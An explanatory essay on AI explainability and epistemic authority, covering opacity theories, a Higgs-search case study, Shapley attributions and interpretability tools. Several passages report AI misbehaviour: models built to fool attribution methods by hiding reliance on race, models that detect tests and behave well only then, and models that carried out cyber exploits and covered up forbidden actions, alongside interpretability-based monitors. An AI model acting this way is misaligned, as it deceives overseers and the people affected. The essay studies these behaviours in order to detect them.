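# Explaining an AI's Outputs and Trusting Its Account of the World: Opacity and Epistemic Authority

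## What are the two problems?

Explainability is the part of AI research that deals with why a system gave a particular output, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan or why a program marked a scan as cancerous. Much of the interest is practical, since people do not want to live with decisions that nobody can give the reasons for. Philosophers of science have a related but different concern. They worry that an AI system may come to have a better account of some part of the world than any person has, and that people may then rely on it without being able to explain or assess its outputs. The two concerns often appear together, and it is easy to assume that an answer to one would also answer the other.

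Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers, billions in the larger models. To build one that recognises handwritten digits, engineers set the numbers at random, feed in a scan of an 8 and look at the output, which at first is no better than a guess. A standard procedure then shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. After many thousands of scans, errors become rare. No one writes a rule such as "an 8 is two loops, one on top of the other". Whatever information the network has about 8s is in the values of those numbers, and a person would learn very little from reading them.

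Now take a biologist who enters the chemical sequence of a protein into a trained network and gets back a prediction of the shape into which the protein folds. She may not know which features of the sequence made a difference, or how the network got from them to this shape and not another. Her difficulty is opacity: a person's lack of knowledge of the steps or learned features that produce a system's output and matter for judging it. (The last few words of the definition are needed. She also does not know which chip in the data centre did the arithmetic, and has no reason to care.)

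Another difficulty may be that the network predicts how proteins fold better than she or anyone else in her field can, while none of them can explain why a protein takes the predicted shape or test the prediction by their own reasoning. The network is then an epistemic authority for her, meaning a source that is better placed than she is to get the truth in some domain, so that she has reason to defer to it. Such authority becomes a problem when its users can neither explain nor assess what it gives them. A pocket calculator is better at long division than almost anyone, but this troubles nobody because people understand division and can check the answer on paper.

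The word "explanation" blurs the two problems because it can refer to a model or to the world. An explanation of a model is an account of how a system works or why it gave a certain output. An explanation of the world is an account of why something outside the system is so, such as why a protein folds as it does. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued against fitting a second, simpler model to a complicated one and presenting the simpler model as the explanation. She noted that "explanation" in this usage refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and called the terminology misleading. Her example is that, according to the black box, people who have fallen behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan. A loan officer who reads this learns something about the software,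 but not why people who miss payments go on to default. They may have lost a job, for example, or already been borrowing to repay other debts.

To understand something, in the sense that matters here, is to grasp the reasons for it well enough to use them and extend them to new cases. A sailor can learn from a tide table when high water will come. If she also grasps that the Moon and the Sun both pull on the sea, she can work out why the tides run highest at new and full moon, and roughly what would happen on a planet with two moons. An accurate prediction, whether from a table or a neural network, gives us knowledge that something is so but may give us no understanding of why.

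### Both problems in one paper

Both problems already appear in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), a paper by the philosopher Paul Humphreys that is older than the current kind of AI. Humphreys was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical questions. He replied that computational science moves human beings away from the centre of the pursuit of knowledge. Theories of knowledge from Locke and Hume to Quine and Kuhn had assumed that the knower is human. Humphreys argued that this assumption no longer fits a growing number of fields, because "there now exist superior, non-human, epistemic authorities".

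He called the resulting difficulty the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how human beings can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. Philosophers had long asked how people can know the world from a merely human standpoint. In that older question, the theories and representations people used to understand the world were suited to human minds, but scientists now have to build them partly to suit machines.

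Humphreys introduced opacity only afterwards, under its own heading. By his definition, roughly, a process is opaque to a person who does not know all the parts of it that matter for knowledge. He listed opacity as one of four issues connected with the predicament. The others are how a computed representation is applied to a real system, the fact that a simulation unfolds in time, and the need to ask what people can do in practice and not just in principle. So opacity is one part of the predicament, which arises because non-human authorities exist. Humphreys did not say there what would make a machine an authority.

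Humphreys's main examples also differ from neural networks in a way that matters for authority. Physicists who simulate the flow of air over a wing write the equations themselves. No group of people could follow the computation step by step, but the physicists know what theory it rests on, so they have at least the beginnings of an explanation of the world before they run it. (Humphreys also discussed simulations of many interacting agents, which produce patterns that nobody programmed and that need new concepts to describe them.) A neural network can be trained without anyone supplying a theory. If it then does better than the experts, there may be no earlier explanation of the world to rely on.

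### The worry in public

Writers for general readers have mostly described the deeper worry as a split between knowledge and understanding. In the introduction to *Alien knowledge*, a long essay on machine learning, David Weinberger (2017) wrote, "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it." Weinberger argued that philosophers since Plato have held that knowledge requires justification as well as true belief. If the justification now lies in a network that no human mind can comprehend, people must either refuse some of what the machines offer or accept knowledge that they cannot justify for themselves. Refusal has a precedent in courts, which already reject some evidence because of how the police obtained it. Josh Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand*, found refusal the more intriguing option and asked where the stakes are so high that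 people should reject a machine's conclusion however much confidence they have in the algorithm.

One of Weinberger's examples is an armillary sphere from 1593, in the Galileo Museum in Florence. Its rings and gears show accurately where the heavenly bodies will appear in the sky, but it puts the Earth at the centre. People today would call the model wrong even if its predictions were as good as Newton's, because they also expect a source of knowledge to reflect how the world works. Weinberger thinks machine learning undermines this expectation because the world itself is too intricate for human minds. He repeated the point in a later essay for the magazine Aeon. In *Learn from machine learning* (2021), Harvard's Berkman Klein Center highlighted the essay's central claim that the inexplicability of these models is "not a drawback but a truth".

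The inference from a complicated model to a complicated world is doubtful. A network that recognises handwritten digits is also an unreadable mass of numbers, even though digits are simple shapes. A model may be complicated because the world is, or only because of the way engineers train it.

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in 2018, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, described three main fears about AI. One was that it may reach its goals and yet "be unable to explain the rationale for its conclusions", which is a fear about opacity. Within a few lines he also asked whether machine decisions might exceed the explanatory powers of human language and reason altogether, and what would become of societies that could no longer interpret their world in terms that mean something to them. A system that cannot state its reasons is different from one whose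 reasons no person could understand, but Kissinger's paragraph joins the two with the word "or".

He later wrote about AI in The Wall Street Journal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* separates the two problems more clearly. They listed transparency with privacy and bias as well-known concerns, then named a more fundamental one, that human reason would no longer be the main way of explaining the world. One of their examples is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers discovered in 2020 by having a model search through millions of compounds in days.

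They stated the worry most compactly in 2023, in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, writing that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". Here, though, they attributed this to the machines solving riddles by processes that remain unknown. If so, the lack of understanding comes from opacity, and finding out how the processes work should remedy it. The earlier article gives less reason to expect this.

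People have often known that something works long before they knew why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also somewhat oversimplified this history when they wrote in 2023 that knowledge and understanding advanced together after the Enlightenment, and that AI breaks with almost all of that past. AI may change how much people know works without knowing why, and how long it takes them to find out.

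### How the problems come apart

KMWorld's *Tools senses and machine learning* describes it as frustrating when a system gives wrong results for reasons nobody can identify, as with a résumé sorter that accepts too few women, but as "a lesson in humility" when a system gives correct results by means nobody can understand. Both systems are opaque, but the first is worse than the people who use it and the second is better. Systems that people can inspect can also be worse or better than their users, which makes four combinations.

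| | Worse than human judgement | Better than human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque** | A poor hiring model | A protein-structure predictor |
| **Open to inspection** | A small scoring rule | A machine-checked proof |

Weinberger took his example of a hiring model from Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. An employer wants a network that finds applicants who will stay for years and win promotion. Women in the training data tended to leave sooner, so the network ends up picking men. The employer may not see this from individual decisions, and a woman who is rejected may not either. An explanation of the model would help, since it could reveal the reliance on sex. Nobody has any reason to defer to the model about who would do the job well, because it offers no superior insight into people's careers.

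The scoring rule comes from Rudin. US courts use a commercial program, COMPAS, to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Anyone can read those rules. Rudin compares the model with COMPAS, not with judges, so its place on the "worse" side of the table is only an illustration. It stands for a case in which the judge knows that the crime was much more serious than the charge suggests. The judge can see that the model leaves this out and can allow for it, so neither opacity nor authority causes a problem.

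AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, raises both problems. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called it the biggest AI breakthrough in science up to that time and said it had prompted deep questions about why people do science. By August 2026, according to Mary Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, it had largely accomplished the task its makers set. No biologist can predict a protein's shape from its sequence with comparable accuracy, or tell from the network's numbers why the protein folds that way.

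That leaves the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it in November 2026 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every inference. Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), and they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for more than 160 years, so on this point the proof plainly goes beyond human judgement. All its steps are available to read, but a guide for human readers was still far from complete in late November. Michael Rubinstein describes the guide as a work in progress in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized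 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof is open to inspection, but Claude, the network that helped to find it, is as opaque as other networks of its kind. The example holds even though nobody is going to read the original 17 million lines, which might lead a strict reader to call the proof opaque too. A determined team could check every line of a shortened version, which runs to about 76,000 lines, and might still not see why the whole proof works.

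So either problem can occur without the other. The hiring model is opaque without being any kind of authority, and the proof's result goes beyond what people can judge for themselves even though every step is visible.

The table simplifies the cases it lists. A system can be better than people at one task and worse at a related one. The hiring model may predict quite accurately who will stay with the firm and still be a bad guide to who deserves the job. Opacity also comes in degrees, and it depends on the person as much as on the system. The engineers who built AlphaFold know things about how it works that a biologist who uses it does not, and a defendant may know nothing about a COMPAS score even though the company has the formula.

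## What makes an AI model opaque?

Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if, at t, X does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X, a stronger condition, if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. A short script is opaque in the first sense to someone who has never learned to program, but they could come to understand it by taking a programming course. No human could go through all the arithmetic behind a modern weather forecast, and for this reason Humphreys thought that large computations are essentially opaque to human beings.

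The word "every" makes the first definition very demanding. A single unknown element is enough for opacity, so the definition treats a person who knows nine tenths of what matters the same as a person who knows none of it. Humphreys was aware of this and left his readers to define partial and full opacity.

The word "relevant" in Humphreys's definition raises more problems. Humphreys pointed out that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step to be convinced, while another finds it trivial enough to leave out. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. If scientists divide a climate simulation coarsely, into the states of the ocean at successive times, they can know the elements quite well because the output shows them. If they divide it finely, into single additions, nobody can know all the elements,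 but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. So the simulation is not clearly opaque in Humphreys's sense under either division. Each person's interests cannot settle what is relevant either, because a process would then be transparent to anyone who did not care how it worked. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

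Another solution is to tie relevance to a decision that somebody has to make. For example, a doctor has to decide whether to trust a network that marks a scan as cancerous. It matters to her decision whether the network reacted to a lump or to a smudge that one hospital's scanner leaves on every image, even if she hasn't thought to ask.

Whether a model counts as opaque may also depend on time. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes a system as opaque when the person responsible cannot follow the steps from input to output in time. He notes that neither users nor engineers can do this for today's language models, and that they may not always manage it afterwards either. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks Humphreys was wrong to mention speed at all, because even the simplest calculation on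 a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a programmer can read the code and the logs once it has finished. Both may be right about different people, since a scientist can wait for the logs but a doctor with a patient in the room often cannot.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores. The first is secrecy, as when the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret. The second is a lack of technical skill, such as the ability to read code. The third is a mismatch between calculations over very many variables at once and the way people reason. These forms need different remedies. A court can order a company to publish its formula, and a school can teach people to read code, but neither would do much about the mismatch. An expert with full access to a large network would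 still be looking at billions of numbers, none of which is a reason for the network's output.

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and asks what a competent expert with full access may still not know. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. One of them, functional transparency, is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers join many smaller models together and add patches that have no basis in theory but make the whole run. After years of this, it is hard to say what the algorithm is.

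Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same quantity with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics of a telescope hanging from a balloon high in the atmosphere, which corrupts the data. Nobody could discover this by reading the code, however well they understood it.

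Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. This counts against Humphreys's earlier view that a process becomes transparent once people can break it down into steps that are acceptable both individually and together. Neural networks seem to support Creel's argument. In a small network, an engineer with the weights (the adjustable numbers) and an input image can trace every unit's response through to the final classification, but may still have no idea why the classification is correct or how much each unit contributed to it.

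Creel also notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that trains the model and the trained model itself. Each can be opaque. A network has inference-opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It has training-opacity when they cannot say how its parameters came from the training data. Doctors give both kinds of reasons for a diagnosis. They may point to the scan ("this patch looks like a tumour") or to the cases they learned from ("earlier patients with your symptoms turned out to have cancer").

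One way to find out what causes each kind of opacity is to start with a model that anybody can read, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), and add the suspected causes one at a time. Nonlinearity, which many people blame, does not seem enough to make a model opaque. It means that outputs do not change in fixed proportion to inputs, which is also true of income tax, since the rate changes at certain thresholds, and taxpayers cope with that. Size is a more likely cause. If the tree had a million questions, nobody could say in general why it gives the answers it does, although it might still be easy to work out from the data how any one question got there. Conversely, a network with only two adjustable numbers is easy to read, but if it was trained on examples in a random order that nobody recorded, and the order affected the result, nobody can say how the two numbers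 came about.

Size is therefore enough to cause inference-opacity, and sensitivity to the order of training is enough to cause training-opacity. It is less certain that size is the only cause of inference-opacity. There seem to be no examples of small models that experts cannot read, but the lack of examples does not prove that there are none.

### How a network learns and what it has learned

Philosophers of science also distinguish between not knowing how training turned a set of random numbers into a working network and not knowing what in the data the finished network relies on. This distinction bears most directly on authority. An explanation of the training would mention layers, weights and the procedure for adjusting them, while an explanation of what the network relies on would mention tumours, proteins or particles.

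The standard example comes from particle physics. The Large Hadron Collider produces about a hundred billion collisions an hour, of which roughly 300 yield a Higgs boson. Physicists cannot observe such particles directly because they decay almost at once into lighter ones, so they have to infer what was there from the decay products. In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) tested whether neural networks could help by distinguishing two processes that leave exactly the same particles. In the first, which is hypothetical, a new, heavy kind of Higgs boson decays in stages and leaves two W bosons and two bottom quarks. The second is the decay of a pair of top quarks, which requires no new physics.

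Physicists can describe each collision in two ways. The low-level description consists of 21 numbers that stay close to what the detector measures, such as the momentum and direction of each particle. The high-level description consists of seven masses that physicists calculate from those measurements. If one particle decayed into two others with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta **p**₁ and **p**₂, its mass m is given by

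m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |**p**₁ + **p**₂|²

in units where the speed of light is 1. When the heavy Higgs bosons really were there, the masses worked out in this way pile up around the right values, which in the study were 425 and 325 GeV, the unit physicists use for particle masses. When the debris came from top quarks, they pile up around the mass of the top quark instead. The seven masses contain no information that is not already in the 21 measurements. They only put it in a form that is easier to use, and it took knowledge of physics to see that this was the form to put it in.

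Baldi and colleagues trained their systems on millions of simulated collisions and tested them on 500,000 others. They compared a five-layer deep network with a shallow network, which had one hidden layer, and with boosted decision trees, which combine many small flowcharts. The scores below give the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen Higgs collision above a randomly chosen top-quark collision. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect sorting would score 1.

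| | 21 measurements | 7 calculated masses | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Shallow network | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The two older methods did better with the masses than with the measurements, so they evidently could not extract from the measurements what physicists had worked out by hand. The deep network did much better with the measurements alone, and adding the masses barely improved its results. Its size does not explain its advantage, since it had slightly fewer adjustable numbers than the largest shallow network tested, which scored only 0.790 on the measurements. In a sample of 100 Higgs collisions among 1,000 others, the deep network working from the measurements would give a signal of 4.9 standard deviations, just under the 5 that physicists usually want before they claim a discovery, while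 the shallow one would give 2.5.

Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep network was automatically discovering the information in the seven masses, and more. They inferred this from the scores and did not find the masses inside the network, whose internal workings they described as notoriously hard to reverse engineer. They also showed that a deep network can be trained to calculate the masses quite accurately, but it does not follow that the network that sorted the collisions was doing so. The deep network's advantage over the shallow one also varies with the problem. In a second test, on particles predicted by supersymmetry, the best deep network scored 0.876 on the low-level measurements and the shallow one 0.867.

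Such networks have not made physicists' own ideas redundant either. Bhardwaj, Konar and Ngairangbam (2024) review later work in *Foundations of automatic feature extraction at LHC* and call the notion that these networks replace the expert "far from reality". They report that networks whose design draws on physics have many advantages besides being easier for people to understand.

Researchers can study how a network learns without studying what it has learned, and vice versa. For example, physicists can test whether a network relies on a particle's mass by removing the information about mass from the data and measuring how far the score drops, without knowing how training progressed. Others have studied how layers change during training by using patterns of dots that represent nothing in particular.

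### Where opacity meets authority

If physicists had never thought of calculating those masses, they would not have known that the debris of one process adds up to certain masses and the debris of the other does not. They would also not have known what the network was relying on, because it was relying on that same fact. The network would have been better than the physicists at sorting collisions because it used a fact about the world that they had missed.

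Opacity about what a network has learned is the kind that bears on its authority. A complete account of how the network was trained would describe a piece of software, and physicists could read it without learning anything about particles. But an account of what the network had learned might teach them some physics. Similarly, a biologist who found out which features of a protein's sequence made the difference to a model's prediction might learn something about folding.

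The deep network scored 0.880 with the measurements and 0.800 with the masses alone, so it was using information that the seven masses do not capture. But its collisions came from simulators that physicists had written, so this information may be a consequence of accepted physics that nobody had noticed, or a quirk of the simulators that real collisions do not share. Sometimes what a network has learned is not new. The employer, for instance, could have found what the hiring model learned about women in the personnel files.

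In the test by Baldi and colleagues, people knew the right answer for every collision and had a theory of why it was right. A search for particles that nobody has predicted has no such answers to train on. *Search for resonances decaying to an anomalous jet and a Higgs boson* describes such a search, using real data from CMS, one of the collider's large detectors. The physicists used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets (sprays of particles from a collision) restores unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as a score for how unusual a jet is. The search found no significant excess of unusual jets. If it had found one, the physicists would have known from the score that these jets were unusual, but not in what way. They would still have had some information about them, because they had designed the search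 around a particular chain of decays and would have had estimates of the masses involved.

### Essential, or a matter of degree?

*Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, a paper on simulation and software engineering, disputes Humphreys's view that simulations are essentially opaque to human beings. It attributes the opacity to modellers' failure to adopt sound engineering practices, and it also objects to treating computational models as superior epistemic authorities. Blaming poor engineering is reasonable for a climate model full of patches, but less convincing for neural networks, since nobody writes the rules they end up with and tidier programming would not make those rules easier to read.

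San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, accepts Humphreys's definitions but thinks philosophers have been too quick to treat opacity as all-or-nothing. A person can learn more about a process over time, and it would be odd to say that the process is just as opaque to her afterwards. Essential opacity is then a minimum set by her abilities. The process cannot become less opaque to her than that, but it may be much more opaque, and the minimum may be lower for someone else.

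Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, rejects Humphreys and Burrell's shared assumption that opacity comes from some limitation of the person, such as a lack of skill or the limits of human nature. Alvarado argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from any agent's limits and would remain without them. Ordinary software offers some support for this. A program with 300 independent either-or branches has 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no person or computer could test them all. Humphreys could reply that his definition covers this case, because if no physically possible agent can know all the relevant elements, the process is essentially opaque to every such agent.

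Much of this dispute seems to depend on which elements count as relevant. If they are the individual operations, then a large network is essentially opaque to human beings and always will be. But people seldom need to know these operations to judge an output. If the relevant elements are the features that a network relies on, there is no general reason to think humans can't understand them. In the case of the seven masses, physicists understood the features long before the network used them. Other features may be harder to understand, and we can't tell how hard from the definition of opacity.

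Simulations are opaque too, as Humphreys's examples show, but because modelers build them from a theory, their main quantities have a meaning before the program runs. In a neural network, only the inputs and outputs have a meaning from the start, and people have to find out later what, if anything, the numbers in between stand for.

Human minds are also opaque, even to themselves. A doctor may sincerely say that a patient's cough led her to a diagnosis when the patient's age actually did, and psychologists have plenty of evidence that people give wrong accounts of their own reasons. A network is more open than a human mind in one respect, because engineers can print out every calculation it performs. In a comment on Schliesser's essay, Kenny Easwaran suggested that much of the opacity in relying on language models is the same kind as the opacity in relying on human experts. Schliesser agreed.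 Another reader was less sure, because people have far more experience of one another than of AI, and because many who want to use language models assume they need nothing like training periods or peer review.

Institutions have long used audits, courts and inquiries to manage human opacity. These work partly because, after a failure, investigators can reconstruct what happened. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, but Schliesser points out that language models have nothing equivalent.

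## What do explainability methods explain?

Suppose a bank's model has turned down a loan application and the applicant wants to know why. An engineer could tell her how much her income counted against her, or how much less debt would have got her the loan. If the model were small enough, the engineer could show her the model itself. If it were a large network, researchers could try to trace the calculation inside it. If it were a language model, somebody could ask it for its reasons. These would all be explanations of the model, but they answer different questions.

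| Method | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input add to this output, compared with a baseline? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change to the input would have changed the output? |
| A model built to be readable | By what rule does the model turn any input into an output? |
| Features and circuits | What do parts of the network represent, and how do they combine to produce the output? |
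| Translation of activity into text | What information does the network hold at this point in the calculation? |
| Stated reasoning | What reasons does the model write down? |

### Dividing up a score

The best-known way to attribute an output to its inputs comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. For a credit model, the players are the facts about an applicant and the winnings are the score, such as her estimated chance of default. Suppose that, given no facts about her, the model outputs 0.1, the average for all applicants. It outputs 0.3 given only her income, 0.2 given only her debt, and 0.6 given both.

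How much income adds depends on whether the model already has her debt. Income raises the score by 0.2 (from 0.1 to 0.3) if it comes first and by 0.4 (from 0.2 to 0.6) if it comes second. Shapley's method averages the two, so income gets 0.3. Debt adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it gets 0.2. The baseline of 0.1 and these two contributions add up to 0.6, the score she received.

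With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The example's two features require only four outputs, but twenty features require more than a million, so in practice the software estimates the sum from a sample.

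The sum fully accounts for the score, but it is not evidence of whether the applicant will repay. The contributions would still add up to the score if the bank's scores were unrelated to repayment, because the arithmetic works for any model.

Even as a description of the model, the two figures are incomplete. Income alone adds 0.2 to the baseline and debt alone adds 0.1, which together would bring the score only to 0.4. The model adds the other 0.2 only when it has both facts, perhaps because it treats heavy debt as much worse on a low income. Shapley's method splits this 0.2 equally between income and debt, so the applicant could not tell from "0.3 and 0.2" that the combination mattered. She might also assume that her score would fall by 0.3 without the information about her income, when it would fall by 0.4.

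The credit a feature gets also depends on how the software handles its absence. Most models cannot run with a blank where the income should be, so the software fills the gap with other people's incomes. If it draws these people at random, a feature that the model ignores always gets zero credit. If it draws people who resemble the applicant in the facts already filled in, an ignored feature can get credit. For example, suppose a model uses only income, but postcode predicts income. Learning the applicant's postcode then changes the score one would expect, so postcode gets part of the credit, and that figure partly reflects where poor people live. Anyone checking for discrimination needs to know which method produced the figure.

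Filling in gaps also lets a dishonest company cheat, because the made-up applicants often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that judged real people by race alone but switched to a harmless feature whenever the input looked artificial. Two popular attribution methods, one based on Shapley's, then often ranked the harmless feature above race.

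### Changing the input or reading the rule

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check. If the bank refuses everyone with a score of 0.5 or more, an engineer can search for a small change to the application that would bring the score below 0.5. The engineer might find that the applicant would have got the loan if she had owed €8,000 instead of €12,000. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running it on the altered application. But other changes would also have worked, such as a higher income or a longer time in her job, and somebody has to decide which one to mention.

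Such advice describes how to change the model's output, and it may be poor financial advice. Suppose the model counts store cards, and a loan applicant would have been approved if she had closed two of hers. Closing them would improve her score but might not make her any better able to repay.

A model that people can read, such as the three rules for predicting arrest that Rudin described, needs no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it. If one of the simpler stand-ins that Rudin objected to agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about it in the other 10 per cent, and if it agreed in every case, nobody would need the black box. This is a strong argument for readable models where the input is a handful of recorded facts, as it often is in lending or parole. It helps less with language models, because nobody knows how to write a readable model that can translate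 a letter or draft a contract. If people are ever to read a language model, they will have to find a way to do it after training.

### Looking inside the network

An attribution may show the applicant that debt counted for 0.2, but not what the network had learned about debt. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim argues that many existing methods likewise make the computation more visible but leave largely unresolved what the network has learned. Gim concludes that for trust in a model to rest on explanation in a strong sense, people need access to the learned structures that produce its outputs, and a good record of predictions is not enough.

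Interpretability researchers look for these structures in a network's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next as the network processes an input. A single unit is usually hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and academic citations. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units, called features, that each respond to only one thing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. A circuit is a chain of features in which the earlier ones drive the later ones.

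The best evidence for a circuit comes from interfering with it. In work that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas active between the mention of Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was using the Texas features to reach its answer, and they were not just a by-product of reading the word "Dallas".

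Results like this cover very little of what a model does. Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it showed might have been artefacts of the tools. Researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, while current models may write thousands of words before they answer. Sparse autoencoders also lose information. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's version of them in 2024, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on the autoencoder's features would strictly be an explanation of that weaker model.

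Researchers have long disagreed about how much these difficulties matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, treated them as problems to solve. A few months later, AI Frontiers' commentary *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the research rested on a flawed assumption. It pointed out that Google DeepMind's researchers had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority that March. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written optimistically about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

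Both companies have since changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

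One reason for the change is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. Another is that partial methods now have more uses. Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and they cannot wait for a full theory of neural networks.

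The critics seem to have been right that full reverse-engineering was not close. But their claim that the research gives no insight into behaviour now looks too strong, because some of the partial methods work fairly well. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables, taken at different positions in text, and some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each cluster and in practice mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning (such as Texas in the Dallas example) more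 reliably than the original did. They ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting, not a finished paper.

### Turning activity into text

Researchers can also translate activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes a set of activations in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together and reward them when the reconstruction is close to the original.

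This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two networks could in principle develop a code in which a sentence about the weather helped the second network reconstruct activations unrelated to weather. In practice, the descriptions read like plausible interpretations, and on the researchers' tests they became more informative during training for all three Claude models studied.

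Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the descriptions to find cases in which the model took itself to be in a test but did not write this down. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the data behind the bad behaviour.

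These descriptions mainly show what information is present, which is not always what the model uses. For example, they can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from the conversation. A bank that found its model had inferred an applicant's gender would have reason to worry, but would still need to find out whether this had affected the decision. It could test this as the researchers tested for Texas, by altering the activations and seeing whether the score changed.

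According to Lindsey, tools that turn activity into text are now the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

### Asking the model

A language model will also explain itself if someone asks. In the March 2025 work, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human-written texts, and had learned to do addition separately. Its explanation was a correct account of why 36 and 59 make 95, but not of how the model had reached that answer.

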